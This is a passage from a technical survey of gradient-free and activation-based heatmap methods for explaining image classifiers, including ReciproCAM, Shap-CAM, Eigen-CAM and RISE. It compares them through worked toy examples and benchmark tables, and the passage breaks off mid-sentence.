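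They expected the near tie on ResNet-50, because its tail lacks the other two networks' stack of dense layers. In a linear tail, removing a channel lowers the logit by the channel's weight times its mean activation, while the gradient depends only on the weight. Ablation-CAM therefore counts the activation twice, once in the weight it gives the channel and once in the map. If the bird's beak were twice as bright, its value in a heatmap weighted by the fall in log-odds would be four times as high.

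Desai and Ramaswamy also tested an adversarial image that lowered VGG-16's confidence in "boxer" from 42 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The "boxer" heatmap still marked the dog, which they count as robustness. However, the heatmap shows only where the remaining evidence for the class is, so a reader can't tell from it that the classifier has almost ruled the class out.

### ReciproCAM: keeping one position

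ReciproCAM edits positions instead of channels. Byun and Lee (2022), in *Recipro-CAM*, multiply the layer by a mask that is 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else, and apply the same mask to every channel. The tail runs on the result, and the class probability becomes that position's value. After doing this for all N positions, the explainer rescales the values y_1 to y_N to run from 0 to 1:

s_n = (y_n − min y) / (max y − min y).

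These values form the heatmap directly, so the method uses no channel weights or weighted sum. It also doesn't need to read the activations, so the model's owner could offer a service that blanks chosen positions and returns the probabilities without revealing the layer's contents.

In the bird example, keeping only the top left cell gives log-odds of 2 and p(bird) of 0.881. Keeping only the empty top right cell leaves the layer at zero, so p(bird) is 0.5. Keeping only either water cell gives log-odds of −0.25 and p(bird) of 0.438. Rescaling turns these four probabilities into (1, 0.14, 0, 0).

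The empty cell is therefore brighter than the water. This happens because the baseline, a blank layer, gives "bird" a probability of 0.5, so a position with no effect scores 0.5 and one that counts against the class scores less. Rescaling then sets the lowest score to zero, and the heatmap no longer shows which value was neutral. In the "fish" heatmap, the water cells get 1, the beak gets 0 and the empty cell gets 0.86, so the empty cell looks like strong evidence for a fish.

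Running the tail once more on a blank layer solves this. Subtracting that score from the others, instead of rescaling, gives (0.381, 0, −0.062, −0.062). Doing the same subtraction with log-odds gives (2, 0, −0.25, −0.25), the exact bird-against-fish map from the previous section. This works for any tail that averages the maps and applies one linear layer. A 7 by 7 layer takes 50 short reruns, compared with about 2,049 images for someone with only read access to a ResNet-50.

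The baseline matters less with a thousand classes, because a blank layer gives each class a probability of about 0.001 if the constants in the logits are similar. But a single position in a 7 by 7 layer has little effect, since the tail averages it with 48 zeros. If the strongest position adds 1.5 to the class's logit and leaves the others unchanged, its score is only about 0.0045. A neutral position could then be up to 22 per cent as bright as the strongest one.

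### A softer mask

Byun and Lee also tried a Gaussian mask, which covers a 3 by 3 block of positions and gives the centre the most weight. The resulting score still goes to the centre. This mask lets the tail receive a feature that extends over several positions, but it also spreads credit to neighbouring ones. With weights of 1 for the centre, 0.5 for the sides and 0.25 for the corners, the bird heatmap would be (1, 0.49, 0.37, 0). The empty cell is now about half as bright as the beak because the two are adjacent.

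On ResNet-50, the Gaussian mask raised ADCC, a 0-to-100 score combining Average Drop, coherency and complexity, only from 80.84 to 80.97. Average Drop worsened from 15.69 to 18.69 per cent, but the heatmaps were more compact. Results on ResNet-101 were similar.

The mask matters more for transformers, which split an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In *ViT-ReciproCAM* (Byun and Lee, 2023), the 3 by 3 mask raised ADCC from 59.03 to 69.11 on one transformer and from 58.58 to 70.34 on a smaller one. Eshghi and colleagues call sensitivity to mask design a recurring weakness of gradient-free methods, and these results suggest that the sensitivity depends on the type of network.

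### ReciproCAM against Score-CAM and Grad-CAM

Byun and Lee tested ReciproCAM on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks. They took the scores for the other methods from Poppi and colleagues and followed the same procedure.

| Network | ADCC: Grad-CAM | ADCC: Score-CAM | ADCC: ReciproCAM | Average Drop: Score-CAM | Average Drop: ReciproCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.5 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 26.1% | 21.5% |
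| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 12.8% | 20.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.4 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 7.2% | 15.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 7.2% | 13.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 80.7 | 5.4% | 12.0% |

ReciproCAM has the best ADCC on every network except VGG-16. Its advantage over Score-CAM comes from smaller heatmaps. On ResNet-50, its complexity is 32.9, against 42.1 for Score-CAM. The network's confidence drops much less with Score-CAM on the five ResNet and ResNeXt networks, perhaps partly because Score-CAM leaves more of the image visible. On ResNet-50, the two methods seem about equally good at ranking pixels, judging by insertion and deletion, which depend only on pixel order. ReciproCAM scores 55.4 on insertion against Score-CAM's 54.2, and both score 13.3 on deletion.

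The example heatmaps are also mixed. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a spoonbill "pelican" with 23 per cent probability. ReciproCAM's heatmap for "pelican" centred on the beak, which suggests a reason for the error, while Score-CAM's was brightest on the surface of the lake. But Score-CAM covered a whole peacock and marked every bird in a group of bramblings, while ReciproCAM gave low values to the bramblings on the left.

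On a ResNet-50 with a consumer graphics card, ReciproCAM took 13.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 16.0 for Grad-CAM and 2,040 for Score-CAM.

### One rerun per channel or per position

Ablation-CAM reruns the rest of the network once per channel in the layer, and ReciproCAM once per spatial position. Deep layers usually have many channels and few positions. For the last block of ResNet-50, with its 7 by 7 grid, Ablation-CAM needs 2,048 reruns and ReciproCAM needs 49. In an earlier layer with a 56 by 56 grid, ReciproCAM would need 3,136 reruns, each through many more layers.

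Rerunning the tail can also take far less computation than the full pass that Score-CAM needs for each mask. The table gives the reruns as an equivalent number of full passes, based on multiplication counts. The VGG-16 figures assume a cut after the last pooling step, where the grid is also 7 by 7.

| Network | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | ReciproCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 full passes | 2,048 reruns, about 1 full pass | 49 reruns, about 0.02 of a full pass |
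| VGG-16 | 512 full passes | 512 reruns, about 4 full passes | 49 reruns, about 0.4 of a full pass |

Byun and Lee describe Ablation-CAM as slow, as does *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021). It is slow when a program reruns the whole network for every channel. Storing the layer's activations and rerunning only the layers after it should be much faster, although actual times also depend on how well the hardware handles many small jobs.

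*Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) reduces the number of reruns by clustering the channels into groups, measuring the effect of removing a group, and repeatedly splitting it into subgroups. Pruning this tree of groups saves further work, and the method takes less than half of Ablation-CAM's time. However, opposite effects within a group can cancel. If one channel adds 0.5 to the log-odds and another subtracts 0.5, removing both changes nothing, so a program that stopped at that group would miss them.

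### Interactions between channels or positions

Ablation-CAM removes one channel at a time and ReciproCAM keeps one position at a time, so both ignore interactions. Ablation-CAM, like EBAnO, can miss redundant evidence, such as a beak and a wing that are each enough for "bird". ReciproCAM finds neither part important if the later layers produce a high score only when both are present. OpenVINO's user guide describes scoring each position in isolation as ReciproCAM's main weakness.

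The Shapley value, from game theory, is one answer. It treats the parts as players who join a game one by one, and credits each player with the average change it causes over all possible orders of joining. For n players,

φ_i = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)],

where v is the class score with only those players present. The values always add up to the difference between the score with all the players and the score with none.

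| How beak and wing add 2 to the log-odds | Remove one at a time | Keep one at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Both are needed | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Shapley value gives both parts credit in both cases but doesn't distinguish between the cases. Comparing the results of removing parts with the results of keeping them reveals more about whether the evidence is redundant.

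Jung and Oh used Shapley values to check how much ablating one channel at a time misses. They treated the channels of VGG-16's chosen layer as players, set absent channels to zero and averaged over 10,000 random orders. The table compares the resulting weights with other methods' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional. It also gives Average Drop for Ablation-CAM and for Shapley weights from 100 orders.

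| Images | Similarity: Score-CAM | Similarity: Grad-CAM | Similarity: Ablation-CAM | Average Drop: Ablation-CAM | Average Drop: Shapley weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.195 | 0.489 | 0.972 | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.181 | 0.404 | 0.888 | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| COCO | 0.157 | 0.441 | 0.908 | 24.0% | 18.3% |

Single ablations come close to the Shapley values, even though VGG-16's tail has several dense layers. On ImageNet, accounting for interactions improves Average Drop by only two points, but the gain is larger on the other two collections. Score-CAM's low similarity fits the earlier argument that its weights measure regions of the image rather than channels. Estimating the Shapley values from 100 channel orders requires about 51,200 reruns for a layer with 512 channels. Jung and Oh's method, LIFT-CAM, approximates them with one backward pass, so it can't be used when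 the model can only be run forwards.

### Shap-CAM and its price

*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats positions, rather than channels, as the players. It sets absent positions to the layer's average value instead of zero. An exact calculation for a 7 by 7 layer would require 2^49 reruns, or about 560 trillion. The paper uses a sampling number of 10,000, which comes to about 490,000 reruns for that layer if each sample is one ordering of the positions.

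The choice of fill changes the result, as the bird example shows. All values in the table use probabilities.

| Method | Beak | Empty cell | Each water cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReciproCAM, rescaled | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| ReciproCAM minus the blank layer | +0.381 | 0 | −0.062 |
| Shapley value, absent cells set to zero | +0.412 | 0 | −0.047 |
| Shapley value, absent cells set to the average | +0.245 | −0.056 | −0.094 |

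When the fill is the average, the empty cell counts against "bird" because it replaces an average cell, which would have contained some beak. The four values also add up to zero. If each channel is filled with its own average, a tail that begins by averaging the maps gives the same output for the filled layer as for the original. The heatmap then shows which positions support the class more than an average position does, not which ones support it.

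On 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues report an Average Drop of 28.0 per cent for Shap-CAM, against 31.5 for Score-CAM, and an Increase in Confidence of 31.8 per cent, against 30.6. Their figures for the other methods are identical to those Wang and colleagues published in 2020, so the Shap-CAM figures may come from a different random sample of images. On PASCAL VOC, Shap-CAM had an Average Drop of 13.2 per cent, against 15.6 for Score-CAM.

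The methods differed less in localization. On VGG-16, 40.45 per cent of Shap-CAM's heatmap lay inside the box around the object, compared with 40.10 per cent for Score-CAM and 39.95 per cent for Grad-CAM. These gains are small for a method that needs thousands of times as many reruns as ReciproCAM.

### Activations that no image produces

Editing a layer may produce activations that the tail never receives in normal use. Setting a single channel to zero is a fairly mild edit, since ReLU already produces many zeros. ReciproCAM's edits are more drastic, because on a 7 by 7 layer each one sets 48 of the 49 positions to zero in every channel, a pattern that no ordinary photograph would produce.

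If the tail only averages the maps and applies one linear layer, this doesn't distort the log-odds, because the same formula holds for all activations. It can matter for other tails. The previous section described a network with the log-odds

2·a1 − 0.5·a2 − 3·max(0, a1 + a2 − 2),

where the last term lowers the score when the layer is very active. For an image with a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, the log-odds are 0.5. ReciproCAM's four reruns give 4, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to 3.5. The masks leave so little activity that the last term never takes effect. Ablation-CAM does detect it, because removing the water raises the log-odds from 0.5 to 4.

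Byun and Lee assume that one position with all its channels contains enough information to make a prediction, because each position of a deep layer responds to a large part of the image. Their results on VGG-16 offer some support, since ReciproCAM's ADCC was 27 points above Grad-CAM's even though the network's dense layers make the tail nonlinear. This is evidence that the heatmaps are useful, but it doesn't show that each position's score is accurate.

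A mask's border can create false edges in an image, but editing the last convolutional layer avoids this problem because no convolution follows. If an earlier layer were masked, later kernels would respond to the sharp border around the one position that remains, though a Gaussian mask would soften that border.

As with Score-CAM's masks, users can check how much the fill value matters by trying another, such as each channel's average over a set of ordinary images.

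### Use in inference-only software

ReciproCAM suits software that can run a trained network but can't compute gradients. It uses only forward operations, so a program can build them into the model file. Intel, where Byun and Lee worked, develops such software, called OpenVINO. OpenVINO's explanation toolkit uses ReciproCAM by default for convolutional classifiers.

OpenVINO's toolkit adds a branch to the model after the chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one. According to OpenVINO's user guide, the branch reruns the rest of the network once for each position, and the model outputs the heatmap alongside its unchanged prediction. A company can therefore keep its existing program and get a heatmap with every prediction. The toolkit accepts models in OpenVINO's own format and in ONNX, and version 1.1.0 added the same function for PyTorch models.

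The guide reports a test on 5,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-18. It compares ReciproCAM with RISE, which uses only the outputs and made 2,000 full passes per image.

| Score | ReciproCAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 89.5 | 87.0 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 33.9 | 34.6 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 25.9 | 8.3 |
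| ADCC (higher is better) | 77.3 | 77.1 |

ReciproCAM does about as well as RISE on most of these scores and takes little more computation than one pass. RISE is much better on Average Drop, but its heatmaps are less compact. On a small transformer, RISE had an ADCC of 74.8, compared with 70.4 for the transformer version of ReciproCAM.

By default, the toolkit also builds a step into the model that rescales the heatmap to a range of 0 to 255. An engineer who wants to distinguish neutral positions from evidence against a class should turn this option off and compare the raw scores with the score of a blank layer. This matters most for classifiers with only two or three classes, such as "defective" and "intact", because a blank layer can give one of them a high probability.

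The toolkit can add the branch only to a model file that is still editable, so the engineer has to add it before compiling the model for a particular chip. Automatic insertion also fails on some designs, including transformers based on Swin, which compute attention within small windows of the image. When insertion fails, the toolkit's automatic mode switches to a method that changes only the input image and needs many more full passes through the model.

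## Eigen-CAM: using the activations without the outputs

Unlike Ablation-CAM and ReciproCAM, which measure how each part of a layer affects a class score, Eigen-CAM uses only the layer's activations. It finds the dominant pattern in the activations for one image and shows where in the image that pattern is strong. This requires read access and a single forward pass, and it works even on networks that have no classes. But the strongest activations aren't necessarily the ones the tail relies on.

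### The dominant pattern in a layer

The method comes from Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*. The explainer arranges the activations in a table F, with one row per position and one column per channel. A 7 by 7 layer with 2,048 channels gives 49 rows and 2,048 columns. Any list of channel weights v turns each row into a single number, the weighted sum of the activations at that position. Among all lists of length 1 (whose squares add up to 1), Eigen-CAM uses the one that makes the squares of those numbers add up to the largest total. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, finds it:

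F = U Σ Vᵀ, heatmap = F·v_1.

Here v_1 is the first column of V. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much of the activation each direction accounts for.

For the bird image, the rows of F are (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2). The two channels are never active in the same cell, so the singular values are the lengths of the columns, which are 4 for the beak and √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 for the water. The first direction is therefore (1, 0), and the heatmap is (4, 0, 0, 0).

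This heatmap marks only the beak, which is correct for "bird". But it marks the beak because the beak channel is more active, not because the beak raises p(bird). The heatmap for "fish" is identical, although the beak is the strongest evidence against "fish".

### What the output probabilities add

Making the water brighter shows how Eigen-CAM differs from the exact map of bird against fish, which divides the log-odds among the cells. The table compares the two maps.

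| Brightness of each water cell | p(bird) | Eigen-CAM | Exact map of bird against fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.818 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, −0.25, −0.25) |
| 3 | 0.777 | (0, 0, 3, 3) | (2, 0, −0.38, −0.38) |

At a brightness of 3, the water's singular value is 4.24, which is larger than the beak's. Eigen-CAM now marks only the water, even though the classifier still predicts "bird" and the water counts against that prediction.

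Eigen-CAM's map and the exact map are weighted sums of the same activation maps. Eigen-CAM's weights, (1, 0) or (0, 1), come from the activations alone. The exact map's weights are proportional to 2 and −0.5 for both images, and an explainer can recover them only by comparing activations with output probabilities. An explainer therefore needs the probabilities to learn how strongly the tail responds to each channel, in which direction, and for which pair of classes. Swapping the labels "bird" and "fish" at the output would reverse the sign of every weight in the exact map but leave Eigen-CAM's map unchanged.

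Descriptions of Eigen-CAM disagree on whether it is class discriminative. The abstract of the journal version, by Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2021), calls it "class discriminative". The documentation of the Python package *grad-cam* describes it as having "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results", and *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that it doesn't reflect the contribution to the class prediction. The formula supports the second view. The package also offers EigenGradCAM, a variant that first multiplies the activations by gradients. This makes the map depend on the class but requires access to the gradients.

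### Drawing boxes around objects

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin tested how well Eigen-CAM locates objects in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They kept the part of each heatmap above a threshold of 5 to 15 per cent of its maximum, depending on the network, and drew a box around the largest piece. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the annotated box well enough. The table gives error rates. The CNN Fixations method traces strong activations back from the class score to the image.

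| Network | CAM | Grad-CAM | CNN Fixations | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.2% | 71.2% | 65.7% | 53.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.1% | 74.3% | 57.5% | 46.3% |
| VGG-16 | 57.2% | 56.5% | 55.2% | 47.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.4% | 75.3% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 48.3% | 64.8% | 54.3% | 55.3% |

Eigen-CAM has the lowest error on four of the five networks, but the methods weren't evaluated in the same way. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin took most of the other methods' figures from an earlier paper, and they explain that those methods located objects only for correct predictions, while Eigen-CAM used every image. This benchmark usually counts a misclassified image as an error even if the box is accurate. If the earlier figures were calculated this way, the other methods' errors include the classifier's mistakes. The results are consistent with this, since Eigen-CAM's advantage is largest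 on AlexNet, the least accurate of these networks, and disappears on ResNet-101, the most accurate.

In *KPCA-CAM*, Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 5,000 images and scored boxes only for images the classifier got right. They also blurred the quarter of each image that a method ranked highest and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. Their method, also called KPCA-CAM, replaces Eigen-CAM's straight directions with curved ones.

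| Network | Correct boxes: Grad-CAM | Correct boxes: Eigen-CAM | Correct boxes: KPCA-CAM | Confidence lost: Grad-CAM | Confidence lost: Eigen-CAM | Confidence lost: KPCA-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 47.9% | 28.3% | 72.5% | 55.4 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 55.1% | 72.4% | 46.8 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 61.5% | 39.8% | 69.3% | 37.1 | 33.7 | 32.3 |

Eigen-CAM now comes well behind Grad-CAM at drawing boxes around objects. Karmani and colleagues attribute this to its heatmaps, which sit on the object but cover too little of it. But blurring the regions it highlights lowers the classifier's confidence almost as much as blurring Grad-CAM's, which is some of the best evidence for activation-only maps. This evidence is limited because blurring a quarter of the image probably hides much of the main object whichever method chooses the pixels.

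### Misclassified and adversarial images

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin argue that gradient methods assume a correct prediction and produce distorted maps when the classifier is wrong. In one of their two examples, VGG-16 assigned a photograph probabilities of 0.543 for "dogsled" and 0.133 for "collie", and Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie. In the other, the top label was "stole" and Eigen-CAM highlighted a tie.

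This can help a user see whether the early layers responded to the object. Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, make the same argument for label-free maps. If the map is bright over the right object, the network may have detected it but classified the image by another object in the scene. But the map doesn't explain why the network predicted "dogsled". A Grad-CAM map that moves to a different region for the wrong label, by contrast, may correctly explain the mistake.

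The adversarial evidence also consists of two images. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin altered them with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a small change that flips the label. They found that Eigen-CAM's maps stayed almost identical while Grad-CAM's changed, and inferred that the noise mainly affects the dense layers at the end of the network. That doesn't follow, because the dense layers are a fixed function whose output can change only if the activations they receive change. An almost identical heatmap shows only that the dominant pattern in the activations survived.

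A weakly activated channel can flip the label. Suppose the bird network had a third channel with a weight of −20 in the log-odds of bird against fish, and noise raised its activation from 0 to 0.1 in every cell. The log-odds would fall from 1.5 to −0.5 and p(bird) from 0.818 to 0.378, but Eigen-CAM's map would still be (4, 0, 0, 0) to within about 0.01.

### Several components with GFR-CAM

Eigen-CAM keeps only the first direction. In the bird image, the second direction is (0, 1), and its map, (0, 0, 2, 2), shows the water. *GFR-CAM* (Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper from the computer vision conference ICCV, uses further components like this one to show secondary objects or separate parts of one object.

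GFR-CAM finds the strongest direction in the activations, subtracts the part of each position's activations that lies along that direction, and then finds the strongest direction in what remains. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Safavigerdini and colleagues stop at three directions because later maps often repeated the same features. In their example images, different maps highlight a lizard's head and its limbs, or different objects in a crowded scene.

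On a ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet images, the first component had an Average Drop of 11.2 per cent, against 12.7 for Grad-CAM, and an Increase in Confidence of 43.3 per cent, against 42.0. The paper also reports an ADCC of 20.3 for GFR-CAM, against 67.2 for Grad-CAM, but putting the paper's own averages for GFR-CAM into the ADCC formula gives about 82, so the ADCC column is hard to trust.

The next table gives results for the later components on a Swin transformer.

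| Component | Average Drop: Eigen-CAM | Average Drop: GFR-CAM | Drop when the region is removed: Eigen-CAM | Drop when the region is removed: GFR-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 91.3% | 80.4% | 21.7% | 26.0% |
| Third | 94.2% | 87.2% | 10.3% | 18.6% |

The second component's Average Drop of 80 per cent could mean that it shows a different object or that it shows nothing useful. Checking whether the region raises the probability of the second object's class would distinguish the two. Safavigerdini and colleagues acknowledge the need for measures designed for several components.

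### One direction under three names

Safavigerdini and colleagues present their procedure as an alternative to principal component analysis, the statistical method behind Eigen-CAM. But for speed they chose the linear version of their procedure, which subtracts one linear direction at a time. This is a standard way of computing principal components, so the two methods should find the same directions.

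In *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024) argue that flattening the layer's grid into rows loses spatial relationships. Their Tucker saliency map uses a decomposition that keeps height and width separate. But in a full decomposition of this kind, the first list of channel weights is the same as the one from the flattened table. Even so, on ResNet-50 they measured an Average Drop of 38.5 per cent for Eigen-CAM and 16.9 per cent for their map.

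Differences in implementation probably explain much of this gap. Many programs for principal component analysis first subtract each channel's mean, a step missing from the formula in *Eigen-CAM*. For the bird image, subtracting the means changes the map to (3.15, −0.54, −1.31, −1.31). The overall sign is arbitrary, so (−3.15, 0.54, 1.31, 1.31) is equally valid, and the water's negative values are not evidence against "bird". A program that then sets negative values to zero would show either the beak alone or everything except the beak. Bouayed and colleagues avoid this problem by taking absolute values. The problem hardly arises when the means are not subtracted, because activations that are never negative give a first direction whose weights can all be zero or positive.

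### Keeping unusually strong activations

The Feature-based Explanation Method (FEM) thresholds each channel separately. Fuad and colleagues introduced it in *Features Understanding in 3D CNNs for Actions Recognition in Video* (2020). According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021), FEM computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation map, marks the positions where the activation is at least μ + σ, and then adds up the marks, weighting each channel by μ. The idea is that rare, strong activations matter most to the decision.

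In the bird image, both channels have a mean of 1. The beak's threshold is 2.73, and its value of 4 passes. The water's threshold is exactly 2, so both water cells just pass, and the heatmap is (1, 0, 1, 1). FEM gives the water the same importance as the beak. If the water filled three cells, its threshold would rise to 2.37 and it would disappear from the heatmap. A channel that is equally active over more than half the layer never reaches its threshold, which could be a problem for objects that fill the picture.

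Ayyar and colleagues compared heatmaps with human gaze on 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, using a VGG-16 trained to recognise architectural styles. FEM scored higher than Grad-CAM on a measure of overlap (0.600 against 0.586) but lower on correlation (0.356 against 0.397). These differences are small compared with the variation between images.

In *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022) tested stability by distorting 50 photographs in four ways, including noise and blur, and making 40 copies of each photograph per distortion. They divided the change in the heatmap by the change in the image. FEM was more stable than Grad-CAM, and with added noise it behaved similarly whether or not the noise changed the predicted class. As with SIDU, this kind of stability isn't clearly desirable.

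Karjauv and Albayrak's LaFAM is even simpler, averaging all the activation maps without weights. For the bird image this gives (2, 0, 1, 1). On a ResNet-50 classifier, the brightest point of LaFAM's map lay on the object in 90.7 per cent of 11,294 ImageNet photographs, against 94.0 per cent for Grad-CAM. On 753 photographs from PASCAL VOC, LaFAM was slightly ahead, at 91.2 per cent against 90.8. These results suggest that finding the main object requires little knowledge of what the tail does.

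### Networks that compare images

Some networks have no class output. In metric learning, a network turns each image into a list of features and assigns a new image to the class of the labelled image whose features are closest. It can therefore recognise classes that weren't in its training data. Methods such as Score-CAM, in their usual form, need a class score, so they can't explain these networks.

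Liao, Gao and Zhang (2023), in *Feature Activation Map*, weight each channel by its share of the cosine similarity between the two images' features. If a further layer transforms the features before the comparison, the method also needs that layer's weights. A later version, SFAM, from Liao, Akpudo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning*, also handles ordinary distance. If d_n is the squared difference between the two images' averages for channel n, its weight after rescaling is

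w_n = (max d − d_n) / (max d − min d).

The channel on which the images agree best gets 1, and the one on which they differ most gets 0.

The bird image has channel averages of (1, 1). When the reference image shows a beak without water, with averages of (1, 0), the weights are 1 for the beak and 0 for the water, and the map is (4, 0, 0, 0). When the reference shows only water, with averages of (0, 1), the map is (0, 0, 2, 2). The reference image therefore determines which features the map highlights, as the class does in other methods. One weakness is that a single channel with a very large difference pushes all the other weights towards 1, which makes the map resemble LaFAM's plain average.

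On bird species absent from training, SFAM's boxes were correct for 69.7 per cent of images with one network, compared with 62.3 per cent for the best competing method. With another network, the figures were 69.1 and 60.3 per cent. SFAM's maps also changed when the experimenters randomised the network's weights.

### Strong activation and actual use

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin assume that training preserves relevant features and smooths out irrelevant ones. Some evidence supports this. In a photograph of a gymnast, Bouayed and colleagues found that label-free maps from classifiers highlighted the gymnast and the balance beam. Maps from networks trained without labels to tell every image apart also highlighted the crowd. The training task seems to influence which activations become strong. Also, in a linear tail, a stronger channel contributes more if the weights are similar.

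Controlled experiments show that a network can rely on a feature that accounts for little of the variation in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly and used each for one output. But in the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation, and the first two principal components captured almost nothing of the hard one. The gap shrank but remained when the network was trained on the hard feature first.

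Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in image networks, though some combinations of design and task reversed them. Their analysis compares activations across many inputs, whereas Eigen-CAM compares positions within one image, so the result doesn't directly give an error rate for heatmaps. It does show that a feature can be essential to the output and still be nearly absent from the dominant directions.

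Someone who also has the output probabilities can check a map with one extra query, by blacking out the region it marks. For the image with the brighter water, this raises p(bird) from 0.777 to 0.881, which shows that the map marked the wrong region.

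## RISE, GEEX and UNBOX: using the outputs alone

Eigen-CAM uses only a layer's activations, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't provide. Users of these interfaces get only class probabilities. They can hide random parts of an image and measure how the probabilities change (RISE), estimate the unavailable gradients (GEEX), or search for descriptions of pictures that score highly for a class (UNBOX). All three methods need many queries to make up for the missing access.

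### RISE: averaging random masks

Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the average class probability over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. RISE estimates this average from N masks:

S(pixel) = [f(X ∘ M_1)·M_1(pixel) + … + f(X ∘ M_N)·M_N(pixel)] / (N·E[M]).

Here M_i(pixel) is 1 if mask i keeps the pixel and 0 if the mask hides it, and E[M] is the average mask value, which is 0.5 if the masks keep half the image.

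The bird image has only 16 on-off masks, so an explainer can test all of them. The table shows p(bird) for each combination of visible cells. It leaves out the empty cell because that cell doesn't change p(bird).

| | No water visible | One water cell visible | Both water cells visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak visible | 0.881 | 0.852 | 0.818 |
| Beak hidden | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.378 |

The average over the eight masks that keep a cell is 0.851 for the beak, 0.644 for the empty cell and 0.621 for each water cell.

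The empty cell scores so high because RISE gives each pixel the mean prediction when it is included, not the change it causes, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows. A cell with no effect therefore gets the mean over all masks, 0.644. A user who doesn't know this number can't tell that the water counts against "bird". Subtracting the mean prediction over the masks that hide each cell fixes this without extra queries and gives (0.412, 0, −0.046, −0.046), almost the same as the Shapley values for this image. The high score for cells with no effect may also help explain why RISE did worst of the five methods at localization in Wang and colleagues' ImageNet test.

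Averaging also discards information about how regions interact. Hiding both water cells raises p(bird) by 0.122 when the beak is hidden but only by 0.063 when it is visible. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes this reduction to one score per region as the main remaining weakness of such methods.

### Thousands of masks

A real image has too many possible masks to try them all, so Petsiuk and colleagues sample 4,000 per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. To make each mask, they switch each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on with probability 0.5, enlarge the grid smoothly and shift it by a random number of pixels.

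Sampling adds noise, which can hide small effects. If an explainer drew the bird masks at random and used RISE's formula, it would need about 6,800 masks before the gap of 0.023 between the empty cell and a water cell reached twice its standard error. Most of this noise comes from chance differences in how often each cell is visible. Subtracting the average score from every mask's score before applying the formula would reduce the number of masks needed to about 650.

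The table gives Petsiuk and colleagues' results on ImageNet. The sliding window method hides one square of the image at a time.

| Method | ResNet-50: deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-50: insertion (higher is better) | VGG-16: deletion | VGG-16: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
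| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE has the best score in every column, although Grad-CAM uses gradients and activations. RISE's maps can also explain mistakes. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep may have been rare in the training data. They acknowledge that some heatmaps contain background noise, especially when objects differ in size.

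In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, however, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) later found that Grad-CAM beat RISE in the pointing game in three of four combinations of network and dataset. On PASCAL VOC with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.4 per cent and RISE 86.4.

### Fewer masks with Sobol indices

Fel and colleagues get more out of each query by measuring how much the output varies. Their masks dim each region by a varying amount instead of switching it on or off, and they take the values from a sequence that covers the possible combinations more evenly than random numbers do. For each mask A_j, the explainer makes a copy C_j that differs only in region i, and queries the classifier with both. The region's total Sobol index is

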